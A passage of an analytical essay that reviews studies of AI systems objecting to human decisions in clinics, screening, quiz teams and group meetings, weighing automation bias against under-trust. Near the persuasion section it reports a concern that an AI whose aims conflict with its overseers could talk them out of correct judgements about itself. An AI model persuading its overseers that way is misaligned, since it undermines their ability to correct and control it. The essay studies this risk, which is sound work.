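Subject to that caution, the study gives a rare estimate of how well people accept a machine's good objections and reject its bad ones. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to sort nearly four suggestions per patient by whether they would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. The percentages below come from dividing the number of suggestions health workers followed by the number they received.

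| Subject of the suggestion | Followed, if it brought the plan closer | Followed, if it took the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

These two columns correspond to a and b in the speaking rule, where a is the chance that a reservation corrects a wrong decision and b is the chance that it spoils a right one. Overall they are almost equal, and Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the "human in the loop" did little to remove poor advice. The health workers were noticeably better than the overall figures suggest at judging suggestions about medicines and about what to tell the patient. They did little better than chance on laboratory tests, where the model's suggestions were more often unhelpful than helpful, so following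 its advice on tests moved their plans away from the physician's more often than towards them.

Better information would have helped only somewhat. When the researchers gave the model the physician's account of the symptoms instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

The health workers knew that their plans would not be carried out, and they were treating a wider range of illness than their job normally involves. They might have weighed the advice more carefully if a patient's treatment had depended on it. Another difference is that the clinics in Nairobi had spent months adjusting the tool to local practice and coaching clinicians in its use. So the Nigerian result doesn't refute the Kenyan one, but it shows that clinicians can be enthusiastic about a tool and write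 better-looking notes even when a doctor at the bedside would recognise almost no gain.

### A second look at mammograms

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague, and the group decides whether to recall the woman for further examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of introducing an AI system called Vara at 12 screening sites. The study, known as PRAIM, covers 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023.

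Vara labels just over half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's work list and has a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5 per cent that look most suspicious. The safety net gives the radiologist no hint before she reads the images. An alert appears only if she calls a highly suspicious examination normal. It marks the worrying area, and she then either changes her assessment or keeps it. The alert is therefore a reservation in the strict sense. The alerts had the following results in the group of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the system.

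| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Breast cancer diagnosed after an accepted alert | 204 |

An alert appeared in fewer than one examination in a hundred, and radiologists dismissed slightly more than half of them. At least 9 per cent of the alerts concerned a cancer, and the true share may be higher because some of the 1,156 dismissed alerts could also have been right. That is low compared with the prescription example, but the alerts still seem worth having because a missed cancer is so serious and a false alarm usually requires only a second look. Radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on an examination in the safety net and 30 seconds on one without any label. At eleven alerts for each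 cancer found, that is very roughly 13 extra minutes of reading per cancer.

The greater burden is on women who are recalled unnecessarily. The accepted alerts led to 337 recalls that did not end in a cancer diagnosis, or fewer than two for each cancer found. Among all recalls in the AI group, there were about six for each cancer. Discussion between radiologists probably helped limit unnecessary recalls, since it stopped half of the accepted alerts from leading to a recall.

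Eisemann and colleagues say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most of them, but the second radiologist could have spotted some independently, and radiologists who know they have a safety net may read a little less carefully. Comparing the AI group with the 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use the system avoids both problems. The researchers estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was nearly the same, at 37 per 1,000 with AI and 38 without.

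That comparison has its own problem because the radiologists chose when to use the system. Some read the examinations labelled "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software handled suspicious images better. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis, giving most weight to comparisons between similar cases, matched on the label and on the radiologists who read the images. Before the adjustment, the recall rate was clearly higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), so here too the correction reversed the direction of a result. A sham comparison, in which there should have been no difference, showed almost none, but its margin of error was about 10 per cent either way, so a bias of several points could remain in the 17.6 per cent. Vara paid for the study and helped to design it and write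 it up.

A biopsy is much firmer evidence than a reviewer's opinion of a note, but it doesn't show whether finding the cancer helped the woman. More than half of the additional cancers found (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Detection of invasive cancers rose less, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, and that increase could have been due to chance. A better test is whether fewer women develop cancers between screening rounds, which the researchers left to a follow-up two to three years later.

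The "normal" label may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists who used the system typically spent 16 seconds on an examination it had labelled normal. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations, or 13 per 100,000. Radiologists who did not use it found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. These numbers are small and are not adjusted for who chose to read which examinations, but they are what one would expect if a reassuring label sometimes led a radiologist to stop looking.

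### From better notes to healthier patients

In Nairobi the same tool clearly improved the notes but did not clearly improve patients' health. One explanation is that clinicians wrote better notes without giving better care. The model works from the notes, and notes written to pass its checks will also look better to other readers. When Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the records in place of physicians, the apparent reduction in treatment errors was 19 and 22 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the physicians' ratings. They acknowledge that clinicians may have been learning to write notes that a language model rates highly.

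Another explanation is that care improved but the trial was too small to detect it. About half of the treatment plans at Penda contained an error, but only 2 per cent of patients had a treatment failure, so most of these errors did no harm that anyone recorded within two weeks. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. If every failure resulted from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13 per cent of errors, the share found in the earlier study, failures would fall from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a fall from 20 to 10, but reliably detecting a fall to 17 would take well over 100,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so it is consistent with a benefit of about three fewer and also with no benefit.

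Asking patients how they feel is cheaper, but their answers can mislead. In the first Nairobi study, 12.3 per cent of patients whose medicines were all appropriate later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who had received an inappropriate one. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may look for it elsewhere, so a tool that stopped needless prescriptions could appear to make care worse by this measure.

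A more efficient trial would focus on visits where the AI raises a serious objection. Visits that produce only green ticks provide little evidence about the value of an objection, yet they make up much of any trial that enrols everyone. In the first study, the reduction in diagnostic errors was 32 per cent in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, twice the reduction across all visits. Researchers could have the software check every patient, show clinicians a random half of the red alerts and hide the rest, and then compare the outcomes of the two groups. Penda's software can already run without showing clinicians its alerts.

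The drawback of hiding alerts is that a clinician may miss a warning about a patient in danger. During the first study, a young adult with chest pain and a racing pulse saw a clinician in the group without alerts and later died. The software had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. An infant with low oxygen also died in the group with alerts, after red alerts that recommended giving oxygen. At that early stage, alerts did not always appear on the screen, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

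## Can people tell a good objection from a bad one?

The health workers in Nigeria followed the model's helpful suggestions only slightly more often than its unhelpful ones. Unless people can tell good objections from bad ones better than that, voicing a reservation helps only when the human is probably wrong.

### Counting changes of mind

Researchers can measure how well people tell good objections from bad ones by recording each person's answer before and after she sees the AI's view, then counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects such counts from seven medical studies, five of which used a simulated AI. The analysis treats every question as having two possible answers, so whenever the specialist and the AI disagree, one of them is right.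 The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts and correspond to a and b in the speaking rule.

| Task | Gave way when the AI was right | Gave way when the AI was wrong | Specialist alone | AI alone | Specialist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 16% | 9% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 41% | 14% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 10% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
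| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 37% | 15% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 34% | 15% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 34% | 22% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 36% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

In every study, the specialists deferred to the AI more often when it was right. Across all seven studies, disagreement with the AI led to 1,716 changes from wrong to right and 855 from right to wrong. The X-ray result is the most impressive but the least reliable, because it rests on 288 decisions, a number that is hard to reconcile with the seven surgeons and 12 images the paper describes.

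The second column shows roughly how large automation bias can be. In the study of bowel lesions, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips with the help of a real AI tool. In 1,494 cases they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 540 of these they gave up the correct diagnosis. Some of these changes would probably have happened on a second look anyway. But when the AI agreed with a correct diagnosis, the endoscopists abandoned it less than 3 per cent of the time, so the AI's disagreement seems to have had a large effect.

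Still, a change from right to wrong doesn't prove that anyone deferred blindly. Suppose a doctor is 60 per cent sure of a diagnosis and an AI disagrees. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers. The chance that the AI is right is then 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 73 per cent. She should switch, though about one time in four she will give up a correct answer. Even an ideal reasoner therefore has a b above zero. To show automation bias, a study has to find people switching to the AI's answer more often than their evidence justifies.

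The same counts show when a person and an AI together beat either one alone. If the person changes her answer only when the AI disagrees with it, then:

gain over the human alone = errors corrected − right decisions spoiled

gain over the AI alone = false alarms dismissed − sound objections dismissed

In the study of heart traces, doctors corrected 71 errors after the AI objected and changed 12 right decisions to wrong ones, so the AI's help improved their decisions overall. But they dismissed 102 sound objections and only 71 false alarms, so they would have done better by copying the AI every time. Only three of the seven studies passed both tests, meaning that people did better with the AI than alone and better than if they had always copied it.

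In the other four studies, the specialists wrongly kept their own answer 1,339 times and wrongly gave it up 169 times. This suggests they fell short of the AI mainly because they trusted it too little. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, call the four studies a "dominance trap" and warn of the opposite problem, that a strong AI can lead people to rely on it too much and stop correcting it.

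### Quiz players with two AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* describes people who filtered advice much better. Its 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI teammates from a pool. On the bonus questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave their final answer. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one team correctly said nitrogen. One AI answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, having made an arithmetic mistake, but the other answered nitrogen, and the team kept its answer.

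The players' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4 per cent, and always knowing which of the two to trust would have given 77.6 per cent, so the players contributed something themselves.

These percentages imply that roughly 570 of 1,440 answers went from wrong to right. The teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one about 11 times, and they kept a wrong answer when an AI had offered the right one about 39 times. These counts are approximate, because the paper elsewhere mentions only about 450 changed answers, and the groups in the next table add up to 1,664 decisions rather than 1,440. Even so, the good changes outnumbered the bad ones many times over.

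| | The two AIs agreed | The two AIs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Team wrong at first, and missed an AI's right answer | 3 of 417 | 36 of 581 |
| Team right at first, and switched to an AI's wrong answer | 0 of 421 | 11 of 245 |

Agreement between the AIs was therefore a useful signal. The most damaging situation was when one AI had the right answer and the other confirmed the team's wrong one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases, and those 20 made up about half of all the corrections they missed. A second AI that shares the human's mistake can thus cancel out a sound reservation. The paper also says that teams were misled more than 10 per cent of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, which conflicts with the zero in the table. The more-than-10-per-cent figure seems to describe cases where the team had the right answer and neither AI supported it. Teams gave up the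 right answer in 8 of those 62 cases.

Most of the teams' wrong first answers were guesses, which are easy to give up, but a reservation matters most when the human has made up her mind. When a team was confident and neither AI agreed with it, the team changed its answer in about 144 of the 157 cases where it was wrong and an AI was right (a = 92 per cent), and in only 5 of the 56 cases where it was right (b = 9 per cent). This is a better result than in any of the medical studies.

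Quiz questions may make it easy to tell good advice from bad. A player who hears the right answer can often recognise it and check it against the clues, but a doctor can't check a diagnosis that way. The players could also see how often each AI was right. When the AIs disagreed and one of them was correct, the teams picked the correct one 27 per cent of the time at first and 75 per cent by the end.

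### Why did radiologists stop rejecting so many findings?

Doctors who use the same AI for years might learn about it too. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed an AI that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, at eight sites of one hospital system. When it finds a suspected clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of these findings in the first year and 12 per cent by the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off.

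One explanation is that the radiologists learned the AI was accurate as they found out which flagged patients really had clots, and so stopped rejecting its sound findings. The other is that they came to trust the AI too much, deferring to it and looking less critically themselves. The researchers add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits, which could reduce rejections whether or not the radiologists believed it.

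Nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the alert, so we can't tell how often it changed their minds. The rejection rate alone is consistent with both explanations. Suppose, for example, that the AI flags 100 scans, of which 85 show a clot and 15 do not.

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | All rejections | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 | 21 |
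| Second year, with learning | 1 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| Second year, with over-trust | 7 | 5 | 12 | 17 |

Even when radiologists trust the findings too much, they make fewer wrong decisions overall, because most of the findings are sound. But the number of false alarms they accept rises from 3 to 10, and the patients affected may take blood thinners for a clot they don't have.

Follow-up scans do not settle the question. Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8 per cent) had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had rejected the AI's finding, the radiologist and the AI agreed at the second scan that there was no clot in 65.4 per cent of cases, and that there was one in 30.8 per cent. These percentages fit a group of 26 patients, 17 without a clot and 8 with one. The eight clots could be ones that the radiologist missed or ones that formed later. Patients who had a second scan were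 also unusual, since doctors rarely repeat such a scan without a reason.

The main problem is that these scans test the findings radiologists rejected, while over-trust would show up among the findings they accepted. A larger sample would not solve this. Patients whose findings were accepted would normally have been treated, so a clear second scan does not show that the first diagnosis was wrong. A better test would have independent specialists reread flagged scans from both years without seeing the AI's marks. If the radiologists had learned, they would have rejected far fewer real clots but nearly as many false alarms as before.

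The AI flagged about 11 per cent of scans, so accepting 18 more of every 100 findings should have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else changed. The researchers saw no discernible change in the overall rate of diagnosis, which stayed at around 10 per cent, though it varied enough from month to month to hide a small rise. Part of the fall in rejections may therefore have come from changes in what the AI flagged or in which sites were using it. The sites adopted it at different times between 2019 and 2022, and the yearly averages give each site equal weight.

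The mortality data are also inconclusive. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent after the AI was introduced. That period included the Covid-19 pandemic and a much larger share of emergency scans, so the rise is weak evidence about the AI's effect.

Radiologists also varied widely around these averages. Those at the 95th percentile for disagreement with the AI in a given year rejected about 65 per cent of its findings at first, 30 per cent by the second year and 50 per cent by the fifth. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then recovered their independence. That is possible, but many radiologists read only a few scans a month, so the extreme rates partly reflect chance.

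### When the pair does worse than the AI alone

The pattern in the heart-trace study, where the AI helped the doctors but would have done better without them, is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, by MIT Sloan's count. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

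This result comes largely from decision tasks, such as classifying a case or making a forecast. In a press release, MIT Sloan (2024) reported that human-AI combinations often fell short on such tasks but showed much more promise on creative ones. Combining the two also tended to improve performance when the human was the stronger partner to begin with and reduce it when the AI was.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The AI alone outperformed people alone mainly on decision tasks, while on creative tasks the two did about equally well.

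A doctor and an AI working together can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the doctor alone. In the bleeding-risk study, the specialists scored 73 per cent alone, the AI 83 per cent and the pair 78 per cent. If the doctor is going to decide in any case, the right comparison is with what she would have done alone, and by that standard the AI's view was worth hearing. The comparison with the AI also matters if a hospital is choosing who should decide.

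The newer analysis has its own weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the less favorable result comes from a small and possibly unusual subset. The individual results also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one job. People gained more when the AI explained itself or when they divided the work with it, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

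### A more persuasive objector

An obvious remedy for under-trust is to make the AI more convincing, and AI systems are already very good at persuasion. In a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked members of the British public to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Of the people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with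 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI in this experiment argued for whatever position it was given, so it did not have to be right. If persuasive skill makes people yield more to every objection, it raises b as well as a. Suppose better wording doubles the odds that a doctor yields, whether or not the objection is sound. For the firm reservation in the earlier example, a would then rise from 50 to 67 per cent and b from 20 to 33 per cent.

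| Chance that the doctor is wrong | Net benefit of the ordinary reservation | Net benefit of the persuasive one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.0 | −5.3 |
| 68% | 25.6 | 32.7 |

When an AI is more persuasive, its well-founded reservations do more good and its poorly founded ones do more harm. A more persuasive AI should also be slower to object, because the probability that the doctor is wrong must be at least 35 per cent, rather than 31, for speaking up to be worthwhile. If the doctor always gives way, a reservation has the same effect as an override, even though the doctor formally makes the decision.

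An AI may change people's minds partly by giving them good reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage mainly to the amount of information it supplies, and relevant facts could help a doctor tell a sound objection from an unsound one, which would raise a more than b. But the quiz players did not always respond to the quality of an argument. Quotation marks and words shared with the question helped predict which AI's explanation they would choose, but were weak signs that its answer was correct. Evidence in the explanation that the AI had understood the question was a much better sign, but did little to predict their choice. An AI could therefore win more arguments by quoting the patient's record more often, even if its accuracy did not improve.

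Hackenburg and colleagues also mention a more serious risk, that an AI whose aims conflict with those of its overseers might talk them out of a correct judgement about the AI itself. A system that objects to its partner's decisions has frequent opportunities to do this, and its partner can't easily tell an objection meant to help from one meant to mislead. The researchers did not test this risk, and they studied opinions about public policy, which differ from a specialist's judgement of a case in front of her. People who knew more about the issue were somewhat harder to sway, but the AI still outdid the human persuaders by about 5 points among them, compared with 7 among people who knew less.

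The AI's advantage also depended on how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. An AI colleague that can answer every reply in a chat has much more room for this kind of persuasion than a one-line warning on a prescribing screen.

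## What does AI dissent do to a group and to trust?

Most of the reservations described so far reached one person, who could accept or dismiss them in private. In a meeting, everyone hears the objection and sees how the others react. People who privately disagree with a decision often go along with it in public, especially when the majority outranks them, so an AI that objects could make it easier for them to speak up. It could also take time and attention that members would otherwise give each other.

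### Real and assigned disagreement

Groups appoint a devil's advocate to prevent groupthink, in which the wish for agreement stops members from examining alternatives. When someone is assigned to attack the favoured option, the others hear its weaknesses and nobody has to volunteer for an unpopular role. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research in which the technique led to better and more creative decisions. But it also notes that advocates struggle to argue for things they don't believe, which can make their arguments superficial, and that colleagues may come to dislike someone who constantly opposes them.

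The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people appointed to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in their listeners, while the devil's advocates tended to prompt thoughts that supported what the listeners already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly found that real differences of opinion did more than an appointed devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for facts that supported their favourite option.

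One likely reason is that an advocate would have objected whatever the group had decided. Someone who objects to every decision has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, so the formula for precision reduces to e, the share of decisions that are wrong. If a committee gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong, 5 per cent of her objections will concern wrong decisions, and her objecting is no evidence that a particular decision is wrong. Her arguments may still be useful, but the members have to judge them on their merits alone. A competent person who objects only when she has doubts is more likely to object to a wrong decision than to a right one, so her objection is evidence of a mistake even before she explains it.

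An AI can produce either sincere dissent or devil's advocacy. It is hard to determine whether a language model believes what it writes, but we can distinguish the two by asking what the AI would have done if the group had chosen differently. A program instructed to oppose the majority would have argued against the other option instead. The prescribing software that found the penicillin allergy would not have raised that objection to an unrelated antibiotic. Its reservation depends on the evidence about the order, so it is more like sincere dissent.

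Listeners may not hear an AI's objection that way, though, because the AI risks nothing by objecting. People could also learn to discount both devil's advocacy and real reservations if a system switches between them from one meeting to the next, unless it makes clear which it is doing.

There is some evidence that an AI in the minority can still change people's minds. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026), people reported their opinions and confidence five times while interacting with several AI agents. On tasks about information, agents that all agreed changed people's opinions fastest. A persistent minority had less influence at first but sometimes led to slower, deeper changes. Social psychologists call this conversion, as opposed to compliance, where people go along with a majority without being persuaded. If the result holds up, measuring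 responses immediately after an objection would underestimate its effect.

### Better decisions or more agreement?

Chiang and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with a language model as devil's advocate. Groups made risk predictions with the help of a recommendation from another AI, and the devil's advocate argued against either the group's majority or the recommendation. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the recommendation appropriately. This result concerns over-trust in a machine, so it is only indirect evidence about AI that disagrees with people. Language models have also improved a great deal since.

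A larger experiment tested whether an AI could improve decisions that people made among themselves. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each participant saw six ratings for each candidate, four that everybody had and two that nobody else had. The best candidate had the most "exceptional" ratings, but each participant's own information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups often fail at it because they dwell on facts everyone already has.

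The AI never saw the ratings and did not know who the best candidate was. Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how much the discussion would benefit from a summary, from a nudge to a quiet member, and from a devil's advocate's argument for an alternative. If the highest score exceeded 70, the AI sent that message. The devil's advocate scored highly when members agreed quickly without exploring other options or raising objections. Its dissent about the candidates was therefore assigned, but it came when it was reasonable to doubt how the group was deciding. An AI can notice that people haven't compared the candidates even when it knows less than they do.

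The AI wrote to everyone at once in a third of the groups and to each member privately in another third, and the rest had no AI. All three members chose the best candidate in 26 of the 46 groups in each AI condition (56.5 per cent), compared with 15 of 46 without AI (32.6 per cent). The odds ratio for each AI condition against no AI was 2.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

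However, this measure counts a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the AI also made unanimous votes much more common. The second and third rows below are calculated from the odds ratios Córdova and colleagues report for reaching a unanimous vote.

| Final vote | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three chose the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
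| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members disagreed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Groups that agreed were right about as often without AI (65 per cent) as with it (70 and 68 per cent). The main difference is that far fewer groups with AI remained divided. This helped participants because they earned a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate, and the additional groups that agreed mostly chose the right person. A committee that decides by majority vote might gain less, because some of the 23 divided groups may have had two votes for the best candidate, which would have been enough to win.

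The AI did more than push people to agree. Groups that received shared messages brought up an average of 2.3 of the privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups that received private messages averaged 1.9, and the difference from groups without AI could be due to chance, but they spent less of their discussion repeating facts that everyone had. These changes are consistent with the AI helping groups pool information, although the experiment cannot show that the changes caused the better decisions.

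The experiment also cannot show how much the dissent contributed. Nearly all participants received a summary and most also received a devil's advocate's argument, so any of the messages, or their combination, could explain the gain. Group members also disagreed from the start, because their information favoured different candidates. A dissenter should be most useful when everyone starts out favouring the same wrong candidate, and the experiment did not test that. The researchers also excluded 42 groups because someone did not cast a final vote. They had announced this rule in advance, but if the AI affected who dropped out, the exclusions could have distorted the comparison slightly.

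Participants did not notice that they were deciding better, and they rated the quality of their discussion and the effort it took about the same in all three conditions. They rated the shared AI higher than the private one on seven of eight questions, especially on how much it felt like collaborating. Some disliked that the private AI told each member something different. The two designs were equally accurate, so choosing the more popular one would have done no harm here, but no one could have told from the ratings whether either was worth having.

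### When the dissenter is junior

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at UNIST, a South Korean university, on groups with unequal authority. They put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and a "junior". The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bold one. Everyone also believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior earned a bonus, though all participants ultimately received the same pay. Each group chose an employee to promote and a firm to hire, making one decision without AI and the other with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Each counterargument first acknowledged the majority's view and then gently questioned it.

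On a scale from 1 to 7, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.92 without AI to 4.68 with it, and their satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Seniors' satisfaction also rose, but by less. Juniors' psychological safety, the sense that one can disagree without being punished, rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but with only 12 juniors the increase could easily have been chance. One junior said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. A senior found the AI useful as a trigger at first but tended to ignore it as the discussion went on, which resembles alert fatigue.

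*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, by Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), adds 12 groups with a different design. The junior could send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own view. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that nobody could tell which objections came from the junior. The seniors did not know about this relay. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed the idea in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, where they expected juniors to feel safer because they could disagree without being identified.

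The relay had the opposite effect. The table gives the juniors' average scores on the same scale of 1 to 7, where a high marginalisation score means they felt excluded.

| Juniors | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI relay and counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalisation | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
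| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The 2026 paper seems to include the 12 groups from the 2025 experiment, since the juniors' average psychological safety and its spread are identical in the two papers and some interview remarks are almost word for word the same. The middle column is therefore probably not a second confirmation of the 2025 experiment. This overlap would also explain why psychological safety looks slightly lower with counterarguments than without AI. The "No AI" column averages all 24 juniors, and those who later used the relay must have started out feeling safer than the others.

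Juniors typed more when they had the relay, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some found the relay hard to use. They had to decide what to tell the AI as well as what to tell the group, then wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. One felt the AI had rephrased their idea too formally.

The more important problem was that the seniors ignored the AI. "The fact that it wasn't a person made the AI's words carry less weight," one of them said. Juniors who had hoped for a stronger voice watched the group pass over their own arguments. A person had supplied the dissent, but the seniors thought it came from the AI and discounted it. Their reaction suggests that dissent loses some of its force when people think it comes from a machine, even if somebody sincerely means it.

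In the Swiss ventilator study, by contrast, clinicians used a machine's data to support objections they voiced themselves. An AI may therefore help a junior more by giving her good grounds to speak up than by speaking for her. This is only a reasonable guess, because both studies were small and neither tested the comparison.

The relay also depends on misleading the seniors about who is objecting. If they found out, they could easily identify the source, because each group has only one junior. They might also start to suspect that the AI's own objections came from the junior, and blame her for arguments she never made.

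These results don't show whether the groups made better decisions, because the tasks had no correct answer. The final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, yet counterarguments made juniors more satisfied even though the juniors seldom got their way. That may be good, since people can accept losing an argument when they feel the group has considered their view. But if the seniors are wrong, the AI has made the juniors more content with a bad decision without improving it.

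### Being criticised and being outvoted

Design work also often lacks a correct answer. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their work unaided, 15 read a written guide to thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 used an AI critic. The critic produced eight objections in two rounds. Each objection took the viewpoint of someone the design might affect and was deliberately adversarial in tone. All the students then revised their drafts.

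| Average per student | Reflection alone | Written guide | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Achieved the design goal, in own opinion (1–7) | 4.87 | 5.07 | 5.40 |

Students who faced objections spent more effort improving the ideas they already had. One had planned a chatbot that would answer every question online. When the AI objected that older people might not use a computer or smartphone, the student changed the chatbot so that it would record the information and pass the conversation to the city's call centre. Some students who received no outside criticism added detail to their ideas, but none rewrote or deleted any.

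The written guide did nearly as well as the AI on most of these measures, and the differences between the two in ideas added and edited could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having to consider objections, whatever their source. But the guide seemed to leave some students stuck, since three neither added nor revised anything, while the AI gave students specific problems to solve. No independent judges rated the finished designs, and the students' own ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment shows that students reconsidered their ideas more, but not that they produced better designs.

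The students rated the AI as fairly enjoyable to use (5.13 out of 7), although one found its constant criticism discouraging. Of the objections they tagged, they marked about half as useful and a quarter as not useful. They could also tell the AI which decisions to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 did, some to protect their plans to use a chatbot or other AI. This control probably made the criticism easier to bear, but it carries the same risk as letting a doctor set her own warning threshold.

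An AI teammate that can vote has more power than one that can only criticize. Hu and colleagues (2025) studied engineering students who each designed a bridge with two AI teammates. *When AI Overrules You* (Psychology Today, 2025) reports that 175 undergraduates worked through 30 trials with teammates called Alex and Taylor. In each trial, all three proposed a change to the structure and voted. The majority's choice went ahead, so Alex and Taylor overrode the student's decision when they voted together against it. The team then saw whether the change had made the bridge better or worse.

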